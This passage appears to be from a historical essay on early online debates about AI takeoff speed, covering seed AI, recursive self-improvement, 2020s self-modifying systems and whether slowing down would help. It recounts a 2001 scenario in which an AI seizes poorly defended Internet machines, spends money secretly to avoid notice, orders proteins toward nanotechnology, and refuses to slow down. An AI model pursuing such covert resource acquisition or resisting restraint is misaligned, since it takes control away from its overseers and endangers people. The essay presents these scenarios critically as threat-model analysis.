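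More thought that Kurzweil's equations might overstate early progress, while old habits and institutions still held it back. But he conceded that they might understate the last stages, when people could adjust their own minds and practice caught up with technology. On this account, psychological and cultural brakes work for decades and then fail more or less together. More did not say how fast the final stage would go, and he had no formal model of the brakes. His position therefore allows a slow approach with a rapid finish, which is harder to distinguish from Yudkowsky's than the 1998 slogan suggests. In 2025 he returned to the subject in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with essays called "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity".

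### Whether the last step follows from the others

More and Yudkowsky agreed that faster thinking is not the same as better thinking and that human enhancement would be gradual. They disagreed about human-level AI, which More thought might remain near the human level for a long time.

More's reason was that the world already contains plenty of human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not worked out how to make anyone much smarter. He saw no reason why AIs of the same ability should do better, and he thought they might find other pursuits just as interesting. He granted that once a superintelligence existed, the next improvement should be easier than the first, but he thought each large improvement might take "years or decades or even centuries".

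Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. His main reply was that an AI with every human ability would be well above human level, because it would also have the speed and accuracy of a computer. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov combined with Deep Blue. The combined player could wonder where to put a queen, pause for a fraction of a second to search a million moves, and have the answer. A programmer who could inspect code in the same way would have a similar advantage. The example makes it plausible that a "human-level" AI would be a superb programmer. But superb programming may not be enough to design a better mind, since More thought the difficulty was a shortage of good ideas about intelligence.

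Yudkowsky conceded more than once that "Max More, as I said, could be right". He noted that all humans have roughly similar intelligence, which might mean that a barrier at that level would also stop AIs. He didn't think so, because genes and an automatic growth process wire the brain without any help from human intelligence. He also considered a future in which "Mildly Transhuman beings", with gigantic and very fast minds but basically human smartness, stay around indefinitely. He listed it as slightly plausible and then called it an "improbability verging on blasphemy". He thought an AI might pause at human level for a few years, while computers doubled in power two or three more times, but for no more than ten years. He gave no calculation for that limit. He later described everything he had written up to 2002 as "completely obsolete".

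By May 2001 Yudkowsky was putting the alternatives more starkly. On the fast path, he wrote, an AI passes a certain threshold and "flashes off to superintelligence", while on the slow path it reaches human level and stays there for fifty years. Neither path matches More's prediction of steady improvement at the pace of research.

More's "years" and Yudkowsky's ten-year limit for a pause at human level overlap, but the two men disagreed about what would come next. Yudkowsky expected a sudden rise far past human ability and on to nanotechnology, while More expected a series of improvements, each requiring real research.

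## Arguments from how a self-improving AI would work

How long an AI would stay near the human level depends partly on what it can do to its own design. Yudkowsky approached this question as an engineer. When Hanson asked him in September 1998 what he based his conclusions on, given that he ruled out comparisons with other kinds of growing intelligence, he answered, in effect, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". The design existed only on paper, but it gave sceptics something more definite to criticise than Vinge's comparison with evolution.

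### What a seed AI would do

In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI would rewrite its source code and its architecture (the overall arrangement of its parts). It would keep redesigning itself until it reached the limits of its hardware or became intelligent enough to create nanotechnology. In this account the AI never runs short of ideas, the problem Hanson and More expected it to have.

People can't improve themselves in this way, because they can't inspect their own neurons and have brain tissue specialised for seeing but none for reading code. The Singularity Institute's *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) therefore proposed giving the program a sense for code. A program can also move to a bigger machine. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) estimated that prefrontal capacity grew about sixfold, relative to other primates, over five million years of human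 evolution. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI project gets a sixfold increase in 3.9 years, and it may get far more at once if a good result attracts money for a larger cluster.

The threshold exists because one improvement can lead to others. Suppose each improvement the programmers make allows the AI to find *m* more of the same size by itself, and each of those leads to *m* more. If *m* is 0.5, one human improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 improvements, including the original. The total is 10 if *m* is 0.9 and 100 if *m* is 0.99. If *m* stays at 1 or above, the series never ends and the AI no longer needs its programmers.

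This sum counts improvements but not the time each one takes, so crossing the threshold does not imply a takeoff in days. If *m* rose gradually, the threshold would not come as a surprise, because programmers would notice the AI multiplying their work by ten, and later by a hundred. A sudden takeoff requires *m* to jump from well below 1 to well above it.

Yudkowsky expected such a jump because he thought of intelligence as a system of interdependent parts, which he arranged in five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He expected a mind without one of its main parts to fail altogether, as a body does without a heart. Evolution has no foresight, so it had to find some other use for each part before general intelligence could appear. Human designers can plan several interlocking parts and install them together. Their first success might be a complete but "imbecilic" mind,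 and even that mind would be a tool for building the rest.

The comparison with the heart supports a threshold for thinking at all, but it doesn't show how capable a mind must be before its improvements sustain themselves. A complete but very stupid mind might be a hopeless programmer and could need decades of human help to become a good one.

### The route from billiard balls to takeoff

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, divided the work into stages. Programmers first get all the parts to produce a single "choreographed" thought, planned in advance. To test whether the AI can form concepts, they then write the concept "three billiard balls" by hand, delete it, and see whether the AI forms it on its own in a simulated world where the concept would be useful. Forming the general concept "number" without help is much harder. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe before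 it could do this.

During this first stage the AI applies rules of thumb to its own rules of thumb, changing itself without understanding what it is doing. In the second stage it uses general intelligence to understand its design, and rewrites itself from Flare, the institute's planned programming language, into machine code. In the third stage, which is more like teaching than programming, people bring the AI's design skills up to human level, or give it more hardware, "until Singularity is reached".

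In the same post Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff as an AI's uninterrupted rise to well past human intelligence without significant further human input. The definition sets no time limit, so such a rise would count as a hard takeoff even if it took twenty years, though it would be soft by the usual definition. Some of the argument about "hard takeoff" on SL4 was therefore about whether an AI would need help, while readers took it to be about speed.

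Yudkowsky thought the takeoff would probably start when the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but was still below the human level. For safety, he wanted programmers to assume it could start much earlier. He believed he knew how to build enough for a hard takeoff, but he did not know how much of it was necessary, so nobody could safely rely on a missing part to prevent one.

In February 2002 Yudkowsky guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into self-improvement and 10% into Friendliness. By that estimate, most of the project would be ordinary research done at human speed.

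### A few large insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to advance in sudden jumps separated by bottlenecks, because he thought AI research had advanced that way. He saw its history as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". He counted among the wins the speech-understanding program HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the analogy-making program Copycat, and Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, which used its rules of thumb to improve those same rules.

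On 10 September 1998 Hanson argued that if half a dozen insights explained most of the progress in AI, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this is plainly false, he concluded that most of the progress came from many small insights, which take years of reading and experience to accumulate.

Yudkowsky more or less wrote the page, giving each of his five wins a sentence. The one for neural networks was to capture a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He then pointed out that general relativity also fits into two sentences, though understanding them takes years. He regarded general relativity as one very complex insight into an existing structure made up of small, medium and large insights.

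This is a large concession to Hanson, because the structure that takes years to learn is the accumulation he had in mind. Yudkowsky also cited the biologist H. Allen Orr, whose mathematical model of adaptation had a few major mutations and exponentially more minor ones. Orr's model supports Hanson's position at least as well as Yudkowsky's.

Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from Lenat's career. After EURISKO, Lenat decided that researchers had already found most of the big wins and that progress now depended on collecting small pieces of knowledge, so he started Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. Hanson trusted Lenat's judgment because Lenat had written EURISKO. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and failed with many small ones, since Cyc had missed all its major goals. By 2002 Yudkowsky was complaining that later AI projects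 had hardly reused EURISKO's methods, although he allowed that reports of its results "may have been mildly exaggerated".

Cyc is good evidence that typing in facts does not produce a mind, but EURISKO is poor evidence for a threshold. EURISKO was built on the big insight and revised its own rules, yet by Yudkowsky's account it produced a spurt of ideas and then levelled off.

John Clark, another list member, thought the size of the insights might not matter. Even if AI needed a billion small ones, he asked, "what happens if their rate of discovery increases astronomically?" Hanson answered that he would first have to hear why the rate should increase so much. He wanted to return to Vinge's version of the Singularity and offered to discuss others in a few weeks.

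Clark did give one reason, which was that all of an AI's evolution would be as quick as cultural change. People inherit their genes but learn their culture, and only culture can change within a lifetime. An AI, he argued, could pass on everything it learned, including changes to its own structure. Hanson agreed that this would make an AI's evolution faster, all else being equal, but said the question was "how fast and is all else really equal".

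Clark had found a weakness in the exchange. A task that needs a million small insights takes a thousand years at a thousand insights a year, but only one year if the insights come a thousand times faster. So Hanson's test does not rule out a fast takeoff. It bears more directly on whether progress would be smooth and whether one project could get far ahead of the rest.

### Evolution, culture and a program that edits itself

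Both men also argued from human prehistory. Yudkowsky thought that the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, had appeared in a sharp leap after ages of stability. Hanson replied that such leaps were short only by comparison with a million years, and that they changed the possible rate of growth without causing a sudden jump in size. He argued that the number of Cro-Magnons did not increase a hundredfold in a few years, so history offered little support for "AI gods in a few weeks".

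Yudkowsky denied that the case was comparable. He argued that evolution had improved human intelligence, which had then improved culture but had not improved itself or evolution. He described this as A being optimised by B, whereas a seed AI would be C optimised by C. Hanson thought that culture already optimised itself, since a society can choose what to teach its children.

The example of culture has the same weakness as Hanson's examples of students and factory workers, because each generation starts with much the same brains. Nobody had an example where the brain's design changed too. This lack of precedent weakens Hanson's comparison, but it is no basis for estimating how fast C would improve.

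For the AI, Yudkowsky wrote the equation *y*′ = *P*(*y*), in which the rate of progress depends on the level the mind has reached. This is the general form of the growth equation, with the crucial function *P* left unspecified. He used it only to show that other people's analogies had the wrong form, and he offered to bet all his worldly possessions that a real AI would not follow it.

He based his actual forecast on imagining the design at work. At first the AI would be unable to form symbols, and then it would get stuck on its own architecture. After breaking through, it would reach human intelligence, which it could easily enhance. He marked the next steps as guesses: a "sudden snap of optimization" would carry it far above humans in every ability, and it could then build much faster computers. He stopped the forecast there, adding that everyone's assumptions, including his own, were probably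 flawed.

The next day Yudkowsky wrote that the debate was either about the dynamics of a specific AI or about "battling analogies, which is basically unresolvable". Hanson thought Yudkowsky's analysis was so opaque that people spent their time trying to understand it. He also thought its assumptions were too unusual to represent whatever Vinge had meant. Yudkowsky was right to ask for a mechanism, but others could check his only by building it, and he had not finished specifying it.

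### Hours or centuries

Later that month Hanson extended his example of the engineer that makes itself 1% smarter. In the new version, an AI works through a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10% better. It gets quicker at testing ideas, but it tries the most promising ones first, so it has to test more and more of them for each success.

Yudkowsky welcomed this argument in his reply on 27 September. He agreed that progress would slow down within any one list, but thought that a more intelligent AI would write a new list. For him, the question was whether the gains from one list were enough to reach the next level of intelligence. He distinguished this from optimisation, which makes the same program run faster. A compiler, which translates code for a machine, can optimise itself, but doing so repeatedly does not make it infinitely fast.

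He compared the AI to a ladder climber whose arms grow longer at each rung, but by less each time. Suppose they grow by 40 centimetres, then 20, then 10, and so on. The total never exceeds 80 centimetres, so the climber can't reach a rung that requires 90 centimetres of growth. An AI that gets stuck in this way needs help from a programmer.

Yudkowsky concluded that each version of the AI would either use up its potential within a few hours or get stuck in a run that would take centuries. In the second case, the programmers would change something and try again. Because computers and people work at such different speeds, he thought "exactly human speed is unlikely".

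This is a weaker argument for an intelligence explosion lasting hours than it seems, because any exact speed is unlikely, not only human speed. Someone with no idea of the right speed might spread guesses about the duration evenly over the powers of ten between one hour and 300 years. About two-fifths of those guesses would fall between a week and ten years, which would leave people time to watch the process and react.

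Yudkowsky also explained why an AI might progress less steadily than human science. Research moves at a fairly constant pace because it involves many ordinary workers, some creative ones and an occasional genius. If all physicists had identical minds, they would get stuck at the limit of their shared ability until they all became Newtons, then get stuck again until they all became Einsteins. Yudkowsky thought an AI would be more like these identical physicists than like a real scientific community, though he knew this was a simplification. However, a project could run many different versions of its AI, which would recover some of the variety.

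Hanson was not persuaded. He wrote that people, firms and sciences also use what they have learned to draw up new lists of ideas, and that this had rarely led to growth faster than exponential. There was always a "potential" for such growth, but he wanted an argument that AI would be different. On 1 October Yudkowsky restated his model in terms of the relations between raw computing power, the speed and size of the code, and intelligence, but he still had no numbers for any of them.

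*Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, a 1999 post to the Extropians list, describes Perry's attempt to write a program of small optimisers that would keep improving themselves. The attempt failed, though it earned him a PhD. According to the post, such a program meets a barrier that it either can't get through or gets through only slowly and tediously. Perry hoped to resume the work on faster machines, and the post leaves open whether a million times more computing power might be enough.

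### Goertzel's three kinds of self-modification

On SL4, people who were trying to write such programs took up the dispute. In February 2002, in the thread "Seed AI milestones", Goertzel distinguished three ways a mind might change itself, using the brain as his example. People already change their high-level methods of learning while the underlying mechanisms stay fixed. An "uber-brain" might also add new neurotransmitters or alter how its neurons conduct signals. A third kind of brain could rebuild itself at the molecular level and replace its neurons with something else.

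Yudkowsky equated the first kind with "weak" self-improvement, in which a fixed process adds to a growing store, as when people accumulate culture. The other two were "strong" because the process itself improves. He quoted a passage warning that growth in a strongly self-improving mind may be slower than exponential early on and faster than exponential later. This claim is more cautious than his forecasts of a takeoff in hours, and it allows for a long, slow start.

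Christian Szegedy, at the University of Bonn, doubted Goertzel's claim that he could define the three kinds mathematically. Szegedy argued that almost every reasonably complex system can in principle compute anything that another can, so the kinds can differ only in efficiency. To prove a difference, Goertzel would have to show that some task must take longer in one system than in another, and such proofs are extremely hard.

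In *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, Goertzel (2002) distinguished three kinds of self-modification. "Noetic" self-modification changes a system's state in a way that makes it smarter, "dynamical" self-modification changes its ways of thinking, and "substructural" self-modification changes its basic components. His example of the third was a person with a brain implant who can multiply a ten-digit number by a nine-digit one in a tenth of a second. He admitted that he couldn't say how this differed in kind from learning a new skill, and thought the difference might be one of degree. But he argued that there is a limit to how intelligent any finite system can become if it never changes its components.

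Szegedy's objection applies to what a system can compute with unlimited time. Efficiency matters most in an argument about speed, and a difference "only" in efficiency could mean a century instead of a day. But he was right that nobody had measured the difference.

Goertzel planned for his AI system, Novamente, to begin by changing itself well above the machine's lowest level. It would rewrite small programs that controlled its thinking, in a language named Sasha after the late Alexander Chislenko. These programs would at first run about a hundred times slower than ordinary C++ code, and he hoped to reduce that to ten times slower. Eugene Leitl, a frequent critic on the list, thought it wrong to give up so much speed when a self-improving program would need more resources than an ordinary one. He also argued that every programmer can handle only so much complexity, and that large teams hardly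 raise that limit.

Atkins, who had experience as a software engineer, defended Goertzel. She argued that people can build a system too complex for any one of them to understand if they divide it into parts that they can understand, and that a computer can do the low-level optimisation later. She thought that most software could be made ten times better without much specialised knowledge, and that owners left it alone because they feared breaking it. But she also thought that even human experts had only rules of thumb for improving a program's design. If she was right about both, self-modification would probably bring large early gains and then much slower progress.

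### Learning from people or from code

In June 2002, in the thread "How hard a Singularity?", Goertzel argued that an AI would have to learn how to think partly by working with people. Mathematics books rarely explain which strategy to try on a new theorem, so students pick this up by reading proofs and asking questions. Programmers learn the same way from other people's code and experienced colleagues. Without this contact, he thought, an AI would have to work out every method for itself and learn to program far more slowly.

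Yudkowsky asked which algorithms would extract these habits of thought from a conversation. He predicted that nothing would happen if Goertzel did not know in advance how the extraction would work. Goertzel said that Novamente's general methods for learning procedures would do it.

Yudkowsky and Goertzel also disagreed about what an AI would master first. Yudkowsky expected it to understand source code long before human language, because it could run experiments on code without knowing anything about the outside world and might find solutions no human would. By comparison, he said, language was in "another galaxy". Goertzel answered that most people can speak but few can program. He thought everyday language required broad knowledge but fairly simple thinking, while code required long and complicated inferences.

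Whether an AI first learns to understand people or to redesign itself affects how quickly it passes human level. If it understands people well before it can redesign itself, people will live and work for a time with an AI of roughly human ability. If it reaches human level by redesigning itself, it can already use the same skill to go further. Goertzel had written that Yudkowsky's approach would therefore leave a smaller gap between human and vastly superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky answered "Quite." Goertzel added that he thought the approach very unlikely to produce a seed AI in the foreseeable future.

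Goertzel's forecast was slower but still dramatic. Once an AI could improve simple programs, he saw nothing to stop it from improving itself. He expected its intelligence to grow exponentially, though he did not know how steep the curve would be. He thought it would probably take years rather than hours to get from the start of deliberate self-modification to superhuman intelligence. He had no calculation either, and based this estimate on his experience of how hard the problem was.

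### One project ahead of the world, or many sharing

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument on a shared blog in late 2008. By then they disagreed mainly about whether a single project could pull far ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view with the path from gears to steam engines to railways, where each invention gave many other people a starting point.

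Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and so on. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have ever had such a large lead in such a general technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up without becoming radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because such tools also need "thousands of small insights" that a large community of builders and users accumulates.

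Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He called the missing factor "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Better tools helped Engelbart's engineers type and share documents, but the engineers still had the same brains. This is again the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. It is a fair answer to the example, but it makes the case for a runaway project depend entirely on a kind of loop that nobody had yet observed.

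Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor leads the rest. A lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks if competitors depend on one another's products, share standards or learn each other's secrets. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added several.

The first factor shows why the old dispute about large and small insights still mattered. Suppose that a project's quality is the number of good choices it makes, and that each choice has an even chance of being good. The typical spread between projects is half the average quality if each makes four choices, but only 1% of the average if each makes ten thousand. Luck or genius can therefore put one project far ahead when there are few choices, but when there are many, a project needs some lasting advantage to get that far ahead.

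Hanson thought that most of an AI's ability would lie in its content, the many particular things it knew, which projects could buy, sell and copy. In a post called "I Heart Cyc" he still sided with Lenat. Yudkowsky put more weight on architecture. He pointed out that nobody could buy a ready-made store of knowledge and plug it into a new AI. Programmers could get records of old chess games, but a program could not use the understanding of chess held by a program with a different design. Hanson expected this to change, because new technologies tend to start in many forms and later converge on a few.

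Hanson has turned out to be closer to the truth about sharing. Most leading language models use versions of one architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Developers can also download a trained model, the ready-made content that Yudkowsky could not find in 2008, and build on it. Neither Lenat nor the 2001 design came close to describing how these models acquire their content. They learn from enormous amounts of text using neural networks, one of the five big wins on Yudkowsky's page. He had compared the early networks' parallel design to an earthworm's brain in *Levels of Organization*.

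The models also support Goertzel's view on learning from people, since they learn from proofs and programs that humans wrote. They did not have to master code before language, as Yudkowsky had expected they would. But he was right that code is unusually good material for practice, because a computer can run a program and check the result thousands of times without waiting for a person.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

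By 2025 researchers had built systems that change themselves at each of the levels Goertzel described. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, is the closest to the loop in the seed AI argument. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang's team replaced the proof with a test on programming problems. A coding agent, made up of a language model and the software that directs it, edits that software. The system then tests the new version and keeps the working versions in an archive, from which it picks the next one to edit.

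Over 80 rounds, the agents went from solving 20% of problems to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second test in several programming languages. They gave themselves better editing tools and learned to compare several solutions to a problem. The gains were smaller when the researchers had the original agent make all the changes. This is direct evidence for the central step in Yudkowsky's argument, that an improved program is better at finding the next improvement.

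The gains were also smaller when the system had no archive and always built on its latest version. Some of the best agents descended from versions that had looked unpromising. Variety therefore helped, as it does in human science, which Yudkowsky contrasted with a single AI. The language model never changed, so the agents could only learn to make better use of it. In Goertzel's terms this was dynamical self-modification, and it had the limit he expected.

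SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does change the model. It reads a passage, writes its own study notes and trains on them, and the researchers reward it for notes that lead to better answers. After two rounds, it correctly answered 47% of questions about passages it could no longer see, against 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. But as it trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. A self-improving AI has to keep its old gains while it adds new ones, a difficulty that people hardly discussed in 1998.

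Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works closer to the hardware. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the system builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, and it made one important piece of the code for training them 23% faster. This cut the total training time by only 1%. These figures imply that the code accounted for about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

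In all three systems, people chose the goal, wrote the test and decided when to start another run. Under Yudkowsky's 2001 definition, a hard takeoff begins when an AI no longer needs that help.

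## The May 2001 dispute over a transformation within days

An AI that no longer needs its programmers still has to get things built before it can transform the world. In May 2001, in an Extropians thread called "making microsingularities", Yudkowsky sketched how an AI might do this in less than a week. Unlike most forecasts on the lists, which gave only a speed, his included steps that other people could check.

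### A diary entry from 1929

The thread began with miniature black holes, which Leitl wanted to discuss as a way of turning matter into energy. On 23 May Finney wrote that he had misread the subject line and expected small Singularities in the social sense, with limited effects, such as a genie that grants only three wishes. He thought building one would be risky, but no different in principle from Yudkowsky's plan to make an AI Friendly.

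Spike Jones, another list member, had been reading his great-grandmother's diary. She wrote nearly every day, yet her entry for 24 October 1929 does not mention the stock market crash. He added that much of the world had never seen a computer and might not notice if an AI took over everything. Harvey Newstrom agreed, and thought list members practically lived in the laboratory and mistook demonstrations for changes in the world. Anne Marie Tobias, who quoted both men, expected the change to reach scientists first, then business people, American farmers, slum dwellers in Nairobi and finally Tibetan goat herders, with the gap between first and last growing exponentially.

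Yudkowsky answered on 24 May that "a significant faction" regarded the Slow Singularity scenario as "silly". He expected the last tribes of hunter-gatherers to become transhuman on the same day as he did. He thought expensive brain implants might spread gradually, in a way that respected cultural differences, but he compared the institute's kind of Singularity to the "Introdus" in Greg Egan's fiction, a mass conversion of people into software. The diary is weak evidence against him, because news of a crash spreads only if people care about it and pass it on, whereas self-copying machines would arrive even where nobody had heard of them.

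### Nanotechnology by courier

Jones then asked whether the computers of 2001 wouldn't be too weak for the fast Singularity the institute had in mind, even if someone built a seed AI that year.

Yudkowsky replied on 25 May that the Internet already had enough computing power for a mind beyond the human level, much of it "poorly defended". The AI would next have to work out how proteins fold. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines its shape and function. Companies already made DNA to order, and laboratories could turn it into protein. An AI that understood folding could have molecular parts made for it and use them to reach "drextech", his word for Drexler's molecular nanotechnology. He estimated that this would take three or four days with FedEx deliveries, or one or two if the AI could spend millions of dollars without anyone noticing. He called this slightly,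 but not extremely, optimistic.

He also argued, in reply to Jones, that there would be no Slow Singularity whether or not the hardware of 2001 was sufficient. If it was sufficient, a seed AI would probably go all the way to superintelligence and nanotechnology. If it was insufficient, the AI would "hum around" and have no significant effect on society.

The dilemma leaves out an AI that is good enough to be useful but not good enough to improve itself quickly. That case is ruled out only if the threshold for self-sustaining improvement is sharp and lies below the point at which an AI starts to matter to anyone else. Language models have been useful in this way for several years. They have changed the way many people work, and none has become superintelligent in a few days. They are not seed AIs in the institute's sense, so they do not refute what Yudkowsky expected of one, but an AI can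 clearly have large effects on society before it reaches any such threshold.

### Bradbury's sum

On 27 May Bradbury put numbers on the hardware. He estimated that a human brain performs at least 10^16 operations a second, and that the Internet had about 10^10 machines performing 10^9 each:

10^9 × 10^10 = 10^19 operations a second

10^19 / 10^16 = 1,000 brains

To get the equivalent of one brain, the AI would need one machine in a thousand, or ten million machines. Bradbury doubted that it could reach that many because most machines were behind firewalls, where he had put several of his own after a break-in.

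His arithmetic is right, but ten billion machines is more than the number of people then alive, and the world had fewer than a billion computers. With a billion, the total falls to 100 brains and the AI needs one machine in a hundred. The figure for the brain is just as uncertain. Moravec's estimate was 10^14, which would reduce one brain's worth from ten million computers to 100,000. The calculation could not show that the hardware was inadequate, and Yudkowsky could not know that it was enough.

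Bradbury had a better argument that did not depend on the exact figures. Like More, he doubted that a human-level mind would know how to redesign itself. A mind that uses all the available hardware also has no spare capacity to copy itself, try out changes and discard the failures. Suppose that one change in a hundred helps and that each takes a week to test. A single mind testing one change at a time would need nearly two years to find each improvement, while a thousand such minds would find about ten a week.

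Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to understand its own code and so choose its changes well. Bradbury's argument therefore applies mainly to an AI that works by trial and error, as evolution does. But the self-modifying programs of the 2020s, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely heavily on trial and error, and each trial takes computing time.

He also objected that an AI planning to spend millions in secret would have to be clever enough to get the money without giving itself away. Until AIs were that clever, he argued, they would improve slowly and "have to save their pennies".

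### Large, slow thoughts

Rogers (2001), in *AI over the Internet*, objected on the same day as Bradbury that ten million computers on slow connections do not add up to one large computer. Machines that are far apart spend much of their time waiting for one another's results, so most hard problems would run more slowly over the Internet than on a good local cluster. Rogers thought this was true of essentially every plausible AI design. He also counted protein folding among the problems that were arguably intractable even with every computer on the Internet. He concluded that Jones was right, but that a "basement AI" unable to take over the Internet was perfectly feasible.

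Yudkowsky would not have started an AI on the Internet either. But he thought an AI that had matured on a local cluster could rewrite itself for slower connections. As an analogy, he imagined a species, evolved to write code, that would think it impossible to make sense of trillions of photons arriving from all directions, though people do this whenever they look at something. Rogers answered that cleverness would not matter if moving to the Internet made the AI less capable. He argued that a distributed system's performance peaks and then falls as the system grows, and that a seed AI would work this out and stay where it was.

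In reply, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI split its work into independent packages and recombine them a second, a minute or an hour later. This would allow "large but very slow thoughts" or a huge number of small, fast ones, he said, but not larger fast thoughts. Rogers estimated that a day's work for a basement cluster might take years over the Internet. In his last message, on 2 June, he invoked Amdahl's law, arguing that any part of the thinking the AI could not distribute would still limit its overall speed.

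One list member noticed a circularity in Yudkowsky's plan. The AI might need the Internet to become superhuman, but be unable to use the Internet until it was already superhuman at redesigning itself. The AI could avoid this problem if it only had to be superhuman at software design, as an "idiot savant super-coder".

Later work partly supports both positions. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained language models on groups of processors that exchanged results about 500 times less often than usual, and the models were just as good. This resembles Yudkowsky's packages. But those processors were powerful machines that their owners had set up for the purpose. Companies training the largest models also still pack processors into a few sites and pay heavily for fast links between them.

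### The protein route since 2001

AI has done best at predicting how proteins fold, the step that Rogers thought might be intractable. In a blind test in late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements could. It can run on a single graphics processor, so predicting protein shapes never required ten million computers.

AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over half a century. In 2001, the public archive of such structures held only about a tenth as many. A seed AI of that year would have had to learn the same skill from far less evidence, or calculate folding from physics, which takes vastly more computing. AlphaFold 2's reliance on decades of experiments is a problem for anyone who expects thought to replace them.

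AlphaFold 2 also predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, whereas the scenario requires finding a sequence that will do a particular job. Programs can now do this too for some jobs, and David Baker received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, alongside two of AlphaFold's developers. A common task is to design a protein that sticks to a chosen target. With BindCraft, a design program published in 2025, between 10% and 100% of the designs that researchers tested were successful, depending on the target. Nobody can be sure beforehand which designs will fail, so laboratories make a batch and test it. Sticking to a target is also much simpler than gripping other molecules and joining them in a set order.

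If a molecular machine needs ten new proteins and each design has an even chance of working, the chance that all ten work at the first attempt is about one in a thousand. The AI could order twenty versions of each protein and almost certainly get at least one working version of every part. But it would still have to find out which versions worked, see how they behaved together, and order again. Suppliers usually take between several days and a few weeks to deliver a gene, so Yudkowsky's three or four days allow one order at most.

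The step from proteins to nanotechnology is the weakest in Yudkowsky's timetable. Drexler proposed in 1981 that engineers begin with designed proteins and use them to make sturdier molecular machines, which would make better ones. Chemists have since built rotors, walkers and simple robots out of molecules, and physicists can position single atoms with a scanning microscope, but nobody has built a general assembler. Ten generations of machines, each needing a two-week round of orders and tests, would take twenty weeks even if nothing went wrong. Ten is a guess, and a superintelligence might manage with fewer, but Yudkowsky's timetable works only if the number is about one.

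### Whether slowing down would help

Samantha Atkins joined the thread on 28 May and wrote that the fast path assumed a lot of "friggin magic", a phrase Tobias had used earlier. People would have to build a superintelligence that was also wise and Friendly, and a miscalculation would be "completely catastrophic". She added that gradual augmentation would bring suffering too, but it might be the only way for people to become more than human without enormous destruction, and nobody would impose it on them.

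About an hour later Yudkowsky answered that the fast path was only a claim about what happens once an AI passes the threshold. "As for Friendliness, I don't see the connection," he added. He said he had called the slow path "silly" to mean that it was "screamingly anthropomorphic", like something from *Star Wars*. Atkins thought this missed her point. She thought it would probably be better for humankind if the full Singularity did not come within a decade or two. She admitted this might be wishful thinking, but she did not believe anyone could make a seed AI both Friendly and wise in that time.

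Brian Atkins, the institute's director, replied that about 150,000 people die every day, so waiting ten years would let a great many people die "just to prevent the survivors from being freaked out". At that rate, the delay would lead to about 548 million deaths, assuming the Singularity would have saved all of those people.

That number, about 9% of the world's population at the time, can also support caution. Counting only people then alive, a ten-year delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of an AI killing everyone by more than nine percentage points. Samantha Atkins feared a catastrophe on that scale, and "freaked out" is a poor description of her concern.

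Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer on 29 May. The thread had been about whether a hard takeoff was possible, he pointed out, and its being undesirable would not make it impossible. He then asked whether deliberately slowing one down would help. He granted that programmers would have longer to work with a near-human AI, which "would still, perhaps, be nice", but a good design should make this unnecessary. He had four objections:

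- An unFriendly AI would refuse to slow down, so the precaution would fail in the very case it was for.
- If all the Friendly AIs agreed to wait, someone would sooner or later build an unFriendly one that didn't. A smart Friendly AI might see this and refuse to wait.
- The news would get out, and the project would have to endure a public panic with a potential superintelligence in the basement.
- Policymakers would put off the decision forever.

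The objection about other builders is the strongest, and its force depends on how far ahead the careful project is. A project two years ahead of its nearest rival can spend nearly two years on tests without losing its lead. If it expects a takeoff within days, it can wait until almost the last moment, so a clear leader risks less by pausing when takeoff is fast. But if several projects are close together, or nobody knows who is ahead, any pause may let a less careful project take the lead.

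Yudkowsky's reason for thinking the extra time unnecessary is much weaker. He assumed that the design was good, but programmers would want to study a near-human AI because they could not be sure of that.

Atkins and Yudkowsky were also discussing different kinds of slowness. She hoped for a later arrival by a different route, human augmentation. He objected to building an AI that could take off and then holding it back. If AI improves slowly because the research is hard, nobody has to restrain it, and the unFriendly AI in his argument has no restraint to refuse, though rivals have more time to catch up.

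### Hibbard, Goertzel and regulation

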